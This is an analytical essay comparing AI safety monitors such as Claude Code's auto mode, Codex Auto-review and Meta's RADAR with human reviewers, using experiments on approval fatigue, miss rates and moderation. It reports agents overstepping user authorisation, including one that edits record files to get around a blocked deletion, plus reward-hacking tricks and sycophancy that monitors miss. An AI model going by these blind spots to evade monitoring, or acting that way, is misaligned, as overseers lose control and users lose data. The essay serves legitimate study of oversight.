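Two large reviews have combined experiments that compare reactions to AI and to people. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, a slight preference for people. At that size, a randomly chosen participant who had judged a person would be more favourable than one who had judged an AI about 56% of the time. By a standard conversion to d, the effect of watching the model in the 2015 experiments was about −0.9 for students and −0.3 in the larger experiment on states.

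Zehnle and colleagues found that average aversion has been shrinking and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of competence and performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. A coding monitor does a safety job in an office setting, so it isn't obvious which group it resembles more.

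Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, attribute the mixed results to two beliefs: how capable people think AI is compared with humans, and how much they think the task calls for attention to the individual. The review covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). The table gives average effects from a version of the analysis that splits the studies at the median of each belief. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

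| | Individual attention matters less | Individual attention matters more |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Checking commands for danger probably belongs in the top left. But many of a monitor's decisions depend on what a particular user meant to authorise, and people may prefer to have a reviewer who knows them make those decisions. The top-left average is also a weak guide to any single case. Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of comparable new studies would find effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would still find aversion.

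Qin and colleagues' review found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues' review found that reactions to robots were the most negative. More importantly for monitors, both reviews measure general preferences between AI and people. Participants in many of the experiments never saw an error, so a small average preference does not rule out a strong reaction to errors.

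*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to errors by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

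This reaction is, if anything, mild. Someone who took the observed success rates at face value and cared only about expected winnings would bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a fall of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had reasons not to take the rates at face value, since they saw only ten attempts and had to write their own instructions. Still, nothing in the bids suggests that people gave up on the tool because it was imperfect. The experiment had no human alternative, so it cannot show whether people judge machine errors more harshly than human ones.

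Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones. The difference in bids was small and not statistically significant, although failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

### When an error should reduce trust

People can reasonably react more harshly to a machine's mistake than to a person's if they know less about the machine. Suppose an operator thinks a new monitor is equally likely to miss 1% or 20% of dangerous commands, and it misses the first one. A miss is 20 times as likely at the higher rate, so the operator should now be about 95% sure that the monitor misses 20%. If the operator had already tested the monitor on 1,000 dangerous commands and counted 170 misses, another miss would only raise the estimated miss rate from 17.0% to 17.1%. Most people have long experience of human carelessness,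 so they learn little from one more lapse by a colleague.

An error can also reveal a fault that will recur. If a monitor approves the deletion of a folder full of junctions because it never checks where junctions lead, it will probably approve the next one too, whereas a person who made the same mistake because they were tired may catch the next one. The monitor might still miss less than a person on average, but the operator now knows of a kind of command it handles much worse. Unless investigation finds a broader fault, the sensible response is to send those commands to someone or something else and keep the monitor for the rest.

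Participants in the 2015 experiments rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the student task, however, people showed little sign of improvement. Their average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round, among those who saw both the human and model forecasts, and 26.6 in the paid round, among all participants. The model's errors were not evidence of a fault that people could avoid, because business students' success is hard to predict from an application and people predicted it less accurately than the model did.

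People have good reason to overrule a machine when they have important information that it lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge in their 2016 paper that large adjustments can improve forecasts in such cases. A programmer who has just read a folder listing that the monitor cannot see has good reason to overrule it, but embarrassment at the monitor's last mistake is not a good reason.

### From individual forecasters to organisations

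The experiments are weaker evidence about organisations that choose monitors, and they cannot show how organisations have responded to monitors' errors. Participants made one choice for a few dollars after seeing at most 15 forecasts. An organisation can test a monitor on thousands of cases, use it for some tasks and not others, and change its mind later. Unlike the participants, it also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation, which could make it either compare error rates more carefully or fear a single public failure more.

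People deciding whether to use a monitor may also be less attached to human judgement than the participants were. In the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. A manager comparing a monitor with employees is closer to the first situation, and a programmer deciding whether to give up approving commands is closer to the second. But approving commands is more tedious than making a few forecasts for money, and users who approve nearly every prompt or switch the checks off do not seem very attached to their own judgement.

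Forecasters in these experiments also learned the true answer each time, but people who use a monitor rarely do. They usually notice a false alarm because it interrupts their work, but may not notice a miss until something breaks. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. People could therefore trust a monitor with many misses and few false alarms more than they should, until a miss causes obvious damage.

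People can also rely too much on a machine. Anthis and colleagues describe this as failing to identify the machine's errors, and distinguish it from the underreliance that algorithm aversion can cause. Researchers call the tendency to favour automated output over human judgement automation bias. Logg and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to advice merely because it was labelled "algorithm", with no evidence that it was better. The advice in their experiments was mostly good, so this trust usually helped, but the same habit would do harm with a monitor that misses most dangerous commands.

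People can make both mistakes about the same machine. The control group who expected the model to rank 30 states exactly right overestimated its accuracy, though it was still the better choice. An operator who overestimates a monitor that badly may remove backups or give agents access to more important systems, which would make the first serious miss more damaging.

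## Controlled comparisons of AI monitors and human reviewers

The most direct way to test whether a monitor is more accurate than a person is to give both the same cases and count their errors. Anthropic did this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, and the monitor made far fewer errors. People have done better in other comparisons, which used different material and very different working conditions.

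### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

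The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
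| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

An operator could combine the two by letting a command run only if both the monitor and the person approve it. In this experiment, that would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone. The person would have had to answer every prompt in every session to stop those six additional commands.

Testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The correlation between the testers' errors and auto mode's was about 0.09, where 0 would mean no relationship, but this somewhat understates how closely the errors were related. The testers caught so few commands that the correlation could not have exceeded 0.14 even if auto mode had blocked every command they caught.

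Even if the testers' errors had been fully independent of the monitor's, the testers would have added little, because they caught only one dangerous command in seven. They would have caught about 16 of the monitor's 116 misses instead of 6, and the pair would have stopped 90.5% of the dangerous commands.

### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

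The usual explanation is approval fatigue. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who has answered 50 prompts then has a 95% chance of never having seen a dangerous one. In their experience, reading each prompt carefully takes time and never changes the outcome, so they learn to approve prompts without reading them. A language model has no such history to learn from within a session, or at least not one that affects its attention in the same way.

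Records from real users are harder to interpret. A high approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic takes users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, quoted an earlier figure of 93% and called such a gate "a speed bump with a logging function". Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is a more useful comparison. The same population pushes back readily when they have a view on the question, although rejecting a plan may only mean that they want the work done differently.

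Fatigue within a session also explains only a small part of the gap. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later, a fall of 12 percentage points, but auto mode's rate was 72 points higher than that of fresh testers. Regular breaks would therefore still leave people far behind the monitor. The testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or seen no reason to care.

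The size of the fall is uncertain. Each tester saw one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the researchers randomized when the command appeared, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

### Doubts about the experiment

The testers were not risking their own work. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable can approve a deletion there without being careless, so a developer working on their own project would probably refuse more of these commands than the 13.6% the testers refused. To match auto mode, though, the developer would have to refuse more than six times as many as the testers did. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, which would have raised their refusal rate.

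The planted commands were probably easier to catch than real mistakes. Each one replaced the command the agent had proposed, so it may have had little to do with the task. An unrelated command should stand out to an attentive person and to a monitor that compares commands with the user's request. The deletion of 48,000 files, by contrast, looked like an ordinary step in the job. Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's March test.

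Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of different ones. If the researchers rotated through 20 commands, the 89% mainly reflects how auto mode handles those 20, and its margin of error is much wider than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

Planting a single command per person also hides differences between people. An average of 13.6% could mean that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven catches almost all of them and the others catch almost none. In the second case, an organisation could use a few planted commands to find its careful reviewers and give them the important work.

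Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell from the catch rates alone which reviewer is better. Auto mode probably is, even if the testers never refused a harmless command. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, auto mode would raise 40 false alarms and stop about 7.5 more dangerous commands than the testers. It would therefore be the better choice if missing a dangerous command does more harm than about five false alarms.

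The experiment is least informative about careful experts. Its testers are a reasonable stand-in for the average user clicking through prompts, but a poor one for an engineer who knows the system and reads each command before a change to a live database. An engineer who caught 95% of dangerous commands would let through fewer than half as many as auto mode did. An operator of critical systems would need to know whether real engineers reach 95%, and for how many commands in a row.

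### Professional reviewers and online video

Human reviewers outperformed AI models in a test of brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content the advertiser does not want beside them. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol brands, for example, have to avoid. The models received each video's title, thumbnail and transcript, along with either the video itself or still frames from it. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol.

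Levi and colleagues report recall, the share of risky videos that a reviewer flags, and precision, the share of flagged videos that are risky. These figures and the number of risky videos in each category give approximate miss and false alarm rates.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Cost of reviewing all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 3% | 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 23% | $56 |
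| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5% | 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 9% | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 7% | $419 |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly less than the professionals did but raised about 140 more false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms than Gemini but missed 36% of the videos about death, injury and conflict. No model came close to the professionals on both misses and false alarms.

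Many of the models' mistakes involved words taken out of context. All six flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two flagged a lawn care company's video titled "grass dealer". The models generally did worse on videos that were not in English. A professional reviewer made the opposite kind of mistake by passing a clip of the fictional serial killer Dexter, which all the models classified correctly. A senior colleague corrected the reviewer's decision.

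The scoring favoured the professionals because their decisions served as the correct answers, except where a senior colleague who checked a sample had overruled them. If a reviewer made an unnoticed error, a model that judged the video correctly was marked wrong. But the senior colleague found errors in only 2–3% of decisions, and the true error rate would have to be many times higher to explain a false alarm rate of 23%.

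A more serious limitation is that these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies now use much better ones. The result is good evidence that trained people can review accurately when reviewing is their job, but it does little to show that they would still beat the best current model.

Even in 2025, an advertiser might sensibly have chosen Gemini 2.0 Flash over the more accurate human reviewers. The model saved $918 but raised about 140 more false alarms, a saving of roughly $6.50 for each extra one. The model was the better choice if wrongly keeping an advertisement off a harmless video cost the advertiser less than that. Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check what it flags. This would remove most of the false alarms, but either the model or the people could miss a risky video. If their errors were independent, together they would miss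 about 5% of risky videos, more than either missed alone.

### Judging research proposals

People also seem better than AI at judging which AI safety research is worth doing. This task differs from deciding whether to block a command, but companies that hand research to agents need someone to review the agents' ideas, and no written policy defines a good research idea.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of research proposals written by a Claude model. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers reported strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate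 that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

The team calculated the human figure from researchers' scores for individual proposals, without having people take the same test. For each proposal in a pair, the team randomly picked one of the two researchers who had taken no part in the discussion behind the label, then checked which proposal had the higher score. The two scores could therefore come from different people, one stricter than the other, which probably makes the human figure too low. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

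The models' scores are even less certain. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of the range expected from chance. Most other models scored closer to 50%, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

Agreeing with researchers also doesn't show that a model is right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues put agreement among the researchers themselves at only 53% before the discussions and without any filtering. The 77% is for people judging the clearest cases against labels that other people had discussed. A researcher reading a stack of proposals alone would be a much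 weaker baseline.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might help either side, so it could widen or narrow the gap.

Other evidence on research judgement is more mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses that rate AI's taste in experiments above a human expert baseline. The human lead in this kind of work may therefore be narrow, and it seems largest where the reviewer has to decide what matters.

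### The same monitor on harder tests

Auto mode missed 11% of attacks in the tester experiment, and its miss rates in other studies range from 7% to 81%. The 7% figure comes from a test in which Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the monitor after seeing some of these attacks, and its miss rate on the full set then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% figure as the miss rate on real work.

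The 81% comes from AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code carry out maintenance jobs such as restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request made the goal clear but left open exactly which items the agent could touch, how many, or how much risk was acceptable. Ji and colleagues then classified 253 state-changing actions as authorised or unauthorised.

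The reported percentages imply that 115 of 142 unauthorised actions went through. Auto mode's monitor never received 51 of those 115, because Claude Code let the agent edit files inside the project without a check. For instance, when the usual command for deleting old files was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded them, which had much the same effect. An operator can fix this kind of miss by sending more actions to the monitor, but that causes more false alarms and slows the work.

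The monitor blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked (30%) and allowed the other 64, a miss rate of 70%. It also blocked 22 of 69 authorised actions (32%), so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November 2026 with newer versions of three coding agents and likewise found no statistically significant difference between how often the monitors blocked authorised and unauthorised actions.

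| Test of auto mode | Source | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attacks, after improvements | Anthropic | 7% |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | Anthropic | 11% |
| Real cases of overstepping | Anthropic | 17% |
| Vague maintenance requests, newer version | Yang, Zhou and colleagues | 54% |
| Vague maintenance requests, actions checked | Ji and colleagues | 70% |
| Vague maintenance requests, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

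Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used such different work. They are right, and the same reasoning applies to the tester experiment. If Anthropic had planted vague oversteps instead of clearly dangerous commands, auto mode might have caught 30% or 46% of them rather than 89%, and the testers might also have caught fewer than 13.6%. Neither team that used AmPermBench tested people, so its results cannot show that a human reviewer would do better.

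Most of the unauthorised actions in the November test broke unstated rules, so a hired tester who read the same request could not have known that the actions were forbidden. The person who wrote the request might well have known, because they knew whose files they meant.

Vague requests also produced more unauthorised actions. When a request named its target, the three agents in the November test overstepped in at most 3% of cases. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code overstepped in 31% of cases and Codex in 75%.

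In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang, Hu and colleagues found a similar spread, with miss rates from below 10% to about 70% across 22 models. Miss rates also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Models were best at detecting plain breaches of safety or permission rules, such as insecure code. They often missed sycophancy, in which the user says something like "I am certain that the answer is D" and the model under review abandons the right answer to agree. Sycophancy may be harder to detect because the fault can be spread across a long chain of plausible reasoning steps, whereas a breach usually leaves a specific line that the monitor can identify.

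Training did not produce a good all-round monitor either. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model to detect insecure code, and its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero. But the trained model missed 86% of cases where code exploited a loophole in how its work would be scored, a weakness that an operator who saw only the insecure-code result would not have noticed. After training on every category, the model still missed 70% of loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training.

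Differences between models can be just as large when the cases stay the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of small open models on identical items from seven collections of harmful and harmless text. One model flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while another flagged 10% and missed 54%. The same human reviewer could look much better or much worse than AI, depending on which model was used for the comparison and which error mattered more.

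### What decides which reviewer does better

Monitors do best when their instructions spell out what counts as a violation. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave an agent a list of orders to process and scored it on the share of the list it completed. The agent could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. The monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had instructions that named both tricks, and it caught all 10 scripted examples. It caught none of the 25 examples of a third trick, padding the list with extra orders and completing those.

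The model usually described the extra orders correctly but did not label them as cheating, even when its instructions defined cheating as any action that raised the score without real progress. A short program with two fixed rules did at least as well as the language models on the two named tricks. The experiment was small and did not include people, though a person who understood the purpose of the score might have seen the problem at once.

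Context helps a monitor mainly when the limits of the user's permission are clear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues had nine models judge the same 227 actions with different amounts of information. With the original vague requests, the models missed 58% of unauthorised actions. Showing them the results of the agent's earlier commands did not help, as they still missed 62%. Stating the limits of the user's permission cut the miss rate to 9%, and adding the earlier results then cut it to 2%.

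For example, a command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number. A monitor given the rule that it must protect other people's jobs still can't tell who owns job 4127 unless it can see the list the agent looked up earlier. The models missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations when they had the rule but not the list, and 4% when they had both. People who wrote the request often know both already, which is their main advantage over a monitor or any outside reviewer, but they lose that advantage when they stop reading the prompts.

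How long people keep reading carefully depends partly on how often they find something. In the brand-safety study, 55% of the videos were risky, so reviewers had a reason to pay attention to each one, and they knew a senior colleague might check their decisions. They caught 97% of the risky videos. Anthropic's testers each saw one planted command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary prompts, and caught 13.6% of them. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to tedium, but an organisation that wants attentive human reviewers would do well to copy the conditions of the brand-safety study, for example by planting test cases and telling reviewers their results.

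The volume of requests then limits where an organisation can use such reviewers. If an engineer who knows the system needs ten minutes to check a risky change properly, one database deletion a week is easily worth the time, but the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration of Codex would take 120 hours. An engineer who tried to clear them in an afternoon would have about 20 seconds for each and would soon have seen as long a run of harmless prompts as the testers who caught 5%.

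## AI monitors in use and how organisations responded to their errors

Operating records cover real work, including vague requests and odd mistakes that the designer of a controlled test might not think of. But users and companies choose which jobs go to a monitor and which go to a person, instead of assigning them at random, so a difference in results may come from the jobs rather than the reviewers.

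### Harm in real coding sessions

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

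This gap is much smaller than in Anthropic's experiment, where paid testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode. With an eightfold gap here, auto mode's rate would have been about 0.8% rather than 2.4%. Real oversteps are probably harder to recognise than planted commands, and some damage comes from actions that auto mode doesn't check.

Users chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Someone about to change a live database has good reason to approve each step by hand, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions would then offer more chances for serious harm, even if people reviewed commands as well as the monitor did. But people who switch on auto mode may be less careful about what their agents can access.

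Many users in manual mode have standing rules that skip the approval prompts, so part of the 6.3% may be harm that nobody was asked to review. The figure reflects how people use manual mode in practice, which an operator choosing a default needs to know, but it is a poor measure of human judgement.

A bigger problem is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ widely even if both modes did the same amount of harm. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%.

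The grading may also have favoured auto mode. If a user approved a deletion they wanted but had not mentioned, a grader looking for an explicit request could count it as unrequested harm, even though the user had consented. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or indicate that it hid the mode from the grading model.

The result is still some evidence, because it agrees with the experiment and has different weaknesses. Anthropic could get a cleaner comparison from its own change of default. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set another mode, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing serious harm per session across all of these accounts before and after that date would remove much of the effect of users choosing their mode.

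Lists of successful catches are weaker evidence. Anthropic describes three catches from its own offices, including one where auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. These examples show that the monitor can prevent expensive accidents, but not how many it misses. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless commands has a 10% chance of at least one block.

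### Why approval rates measure convenience

OpenAI's best-known figures for Codex's Auto-review are approval rates. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox, and that 99.93% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox, go ahead. They list both figures under usability and test safety separately. A high approval rate does not show that a monitor is safe, because a monitor that approved everything would have the highest rate possible. The last column of the table includes the score of this hypothetical monitor for comparison.

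| Measure | Auto-review | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 99.1% | 100% |
| All actions that go ahead | 99.93% | 100% |
| Overeager actions blocked | 90.3% | 0% |
| Prompt injections blocked | 99.3% | 0% |
| Harmful runs caught in a hard benchmark | 96.1% | 0% |

When dangerous requests are rare, a monitor's approval rate barely changes even if it stops blocking them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and the monitor blocks 9 of those 10. If it started approving all 10, its approval rate would rise by 0.09 percentage points, which an operator would probably take for noise.

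Denials are also hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review's approval rate on requests that users had approved, some presumably by reflex. When Auto-review denied one of these requests, it may have interrupted legitimate work or caught something the user had missed. To find out, someone would have to examine the denied requests and a sample of the approved ones.

The safety figures come from existing test sets and artificial cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. Overeager actions are those that go beyond what the user wanted, such as weakening a security setting or permanently deleting something. The 99.3% for prompt injection covers three kinds of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to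 block. The benchmark figure somewhat overstates Auto-review's performance, because it counts a harmful run as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, even the wrong one.

Auto-review did less well in a test that Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 19% of the attempts succeeded with no monitor and about 6% with Auto-review, so the monitor stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without it, fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode's monitor to prevent.

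OpenAI published no results for users on the same artificial cases, so its figures are better suited to checking Auto-review against an absolute limit than to deciding whether it performs better than the person it replaces.

### A low incident rate for low-risk code

Meta lets an automated system called RADAR approve some changes to its code with no human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live systems) at one fiftieth the rate.

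RADAR handles the safer changes, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. It excludes open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law. For most of the rest, a statistical model scores how likely each change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a cut-off continue. A language model then reads the code and approves it only if it rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code. Even if the language model approved everything it received, the incident rate would probably still be low.

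The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes would cause 40% of incidents, so even without any review, their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's. RADAR's advantage is also much larger for incidents, which the score was mainly built to predict, than for reversals.

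Adams and colleagues mention that experts at Meta examined all of the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This comes closer to a human baseline than the ratios do, because it is a judgement about the same cases. But it still depends on experts guessing what a colleague would have noticed, and it can't show how many harmless changes people would have held up.

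Meta relaxed the cut-off so that RADAR could consider the safest half of changes, as ranked by the risk score, instead of only the safest quarter. If RADAR had been safe only because it handled trivial changes, incidents should have become more common as harder ones came in. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they give the same ratios for the whole set of changes and no separate figures for before and after Meta relaxed the cut-off.

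The combined figure still limits how high the incident rate for the newly admitted changes can have been, but the limit depends on their share of the changes RADAR reviewed. If they made up 20% and caused all of RADAR's incidents, their rate would be five times the combined rate, or one tenth of the rate for changes outside RADAR. If they made up only 2%, their rate could have been as high as the rate outside RADAR.

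RADAR's ratio also improves as it takes over more of the safe changes, even if its reviewing doesn't, because the changes left to people become riskier on average. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish cause and that other parts of the system changed at the same time. The next time Meta relaxes the cut-off, it could send a random half of the newly eligible changes to people for a few weeks. It could then directly compare RADAR with human reviewers on the cases where it is unsure.

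Total damage can also rise while the error rate falls. Cornelißen (2026) summarises internal Meta figures obtained by Reuters in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*. Over a year, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, major technical and security incidents by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing incidents by 70%. If the first two figures covered the same work, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half even as the total rose. Nothing ties the rise in total incidents to RADAR, but a company that tracked only incidents per change would have missed it.

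### Meta's retreat from automated moderation, and its return

Meta also cut back automated enforcement of its content rules in January 2025, after admitting that it was making too many mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been wrong. Meta kept scanning automatically for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations, it began to wait for a user report before acting, and it required more confidence before removing a post.

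Meta changed its threshold but kept its monitors, and comparing the harms of different errors supports the general direction of that change. Missing an insult does far less harm than missing child exploitation, so Meta should need stronger evidence before removing a suspected insult. Kaplan's figure is the share of removals that were mistaken, which sounds worse than a false alarm rate would. Removals made up less than 1% of what people posted, so Meta was wrongly removing less than 0.2% of all content. Kaplan gave no human error rate for comparison.

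By May 2025, Meta was reporting about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as before. Bullying and graphic violence had become slightly more common on Facebook, as one would expect after a move to a more lenient threshold. Meta also wrote in the same report that it had begun to see language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025).

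Meta announced a much larger expansion of AI moderation in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described plans to rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, whose staff had reviewed posts by hand. Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently beat its existing methods, and Meta (2026) listed early test results. In the most useful result, on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower.

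If that result holds up, the AI misses fewer violations than the human teams and wrongly removes fewer posts. Suppose review teams remove 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly, and "rate of mistakes" means the share of removals that are wrong. An AI that caught twice as many real violations with a 60% lower rate of mistakes would remove about 174 posts, 14 of them wrongly. Neither users who want fewer wrongful removals nor those who want less solicitation would have reason to prefer the human teams.

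Meta's other examples are harder to use as evidence. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but gives no figure for the legitimate messages it also stopped. User reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%, which is a real outcome, but companies pick their best results for announcements.

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the share could pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reported that, in Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, from the Ukrainian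 outlet Економічна правда, described these tests as preliminary and said they had taken place since March.

The size of this improvement is hard to judge without the human error rates. If people catch 50% of violations, finding 10% more lowers the miss rate only from 50% to 45%. If people catch 90%, it lowers the miss rate from 10% to 1%. An average can also hide types of content or languages where the models do worse than people. Based on these figures, Meta could reasonably have the models review solicitation and keep people reviewing satire.

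The test results may not apply to the model now making the decisions. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A comparison between people and Gemini would be weak evidence of how Muse Spark performs, just as error rates for one coding monitor don't apply to another.

Some employees objected to the speed of the rollout. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's complaint that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid change. The complaint about harmless posts is compatible with Meta's figures, since a model that makes 13% fewer errors than people still makes 87 for every 100 of theirs. heise online reports a more serious complaint, that Meta lacks adequate measures of how well the models perform. If so, the company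 can't know whether it has met its own standard. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that it is making the change to save money, although the Financial Times put the expected savings in the billions of dollars a year.

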